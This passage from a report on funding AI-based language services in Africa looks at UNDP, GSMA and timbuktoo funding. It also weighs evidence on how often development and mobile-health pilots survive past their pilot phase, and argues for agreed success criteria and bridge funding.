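None of these accounts connects the initiative to the GSMA partnership. UNDP lists its GSMA announcement as related reading below the October release but does not mention the GSMA in the text. A connection would be sensible, as the delegation reached Abidjan three days after UNDP signed with the GSMA, and UNDP says the initiative could fund services such as voice advice for farmers in their own languages. But a service that needs $100,000 a year is probably too small for a development bank to finance as a separate project. A ministry would have a better chance of getting the money if it included the service in a larger loan for digital health or farming.

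The Nairobi forum also produced a smaller offer, the Harmonic Africa Startup Acceleration Programme, which the Italian embassy says has an initial "investment envelope" of €50 million. The programme works with UNDP and Italy's AI Hub and is for "high-growth" start-ups, so, like timbuktoo's venture funds, it is a poor fit for a service that will never earn much.

### How often pilots last

There is little evidence on how many projects outlast their pilot phase, and most of it predates current AI. The best-known count comes from Uganda, where about 23 of 36 mobile-health projects in 2008 and 2009 did not get beyond the pilot phase. Mark Tomlinson and colleagues cited it in *PLoS Medicine* in 2013. The count covers one country and one field, and it doesn't separate projects that failed from projects that worked but lost their funding. Uganda's health ministry was so concerned by the number of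 uncoordinated pilots that in January 2012 it ordered a halt to digital-health projects it had not approved.

In a broader estimate from 2003, Richard Heeks of the University of Manchester judged that 35% of government computer projects in developing and formerly communist countries failed completely, including systems that officials abandoned soon after launch. Another 50% missed major goals or had serious unwanted effects, and 15% succeeded. Heeks drew on surveys and reported cases rather than a random sample, and he included full-scale systems as well as pilots. His figures are a reason to expect many disappointments, but we can't use them to calculate the odds for an African language service in 2026.

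UNDP has more recent numbers from timbuktoo's health technology hub in Rwanda. The first group of 15 start-ups received $375,000 in grants, or $25,000 each, and went on to raise $4.2 million, about $11 for every grant dollar. Nearly three-quarters of them were also in talks over a further $15 million. These results are encouraging, but they measure fundraising, not whether the companies survive. UNDP had picked promising companies, some of which would probably have raised money anyway, and did not compare them with similar ones that received nothing.

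A few large deals can also raise an average. Mobihealth, which had been operating since 2017, obtained a $1.5 million facility from the African Export-Import Bank after its timbuktoo grant. If UNDP included that in the $4.2 million, one company accounts for more than a third of the total. For comparison, a $25,000 grant would pay for about three months of the 12,000-user text service.

A high closure rate is not necessarily a bad sign, because a pilot is meant to test cheaply whether an idea works. Suppose a funder supports 20 pilots at $100,000 each and only five deserve to continue. It has spent $400,000 for each good service, which may be much less than the cost of launching one bad tool across a country. If nearly every pilot survived, the funder might be choosing ideas that were too safe, or continuing to fund weak ones to avoid embarrassment.

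This is a good defence when a pilot closes because of what the funder learned. A farming line that gives wrong pesticide doses ought to close. But the defence fails if a line with accurate answers and regular callers closes because its grant ended in month 18 and the ministry's money wasn't due until month 25. Funders could separate the two cases by agreeing at the start on the accuracy, use and cost per person that a pilot must achieve, and hold back some money for pilots that succeed. For about the amount of one grant at the top of the GSMA's range, a funder could keep three text services, each with 12,000 users, open for a year while their operators looked for a customer.
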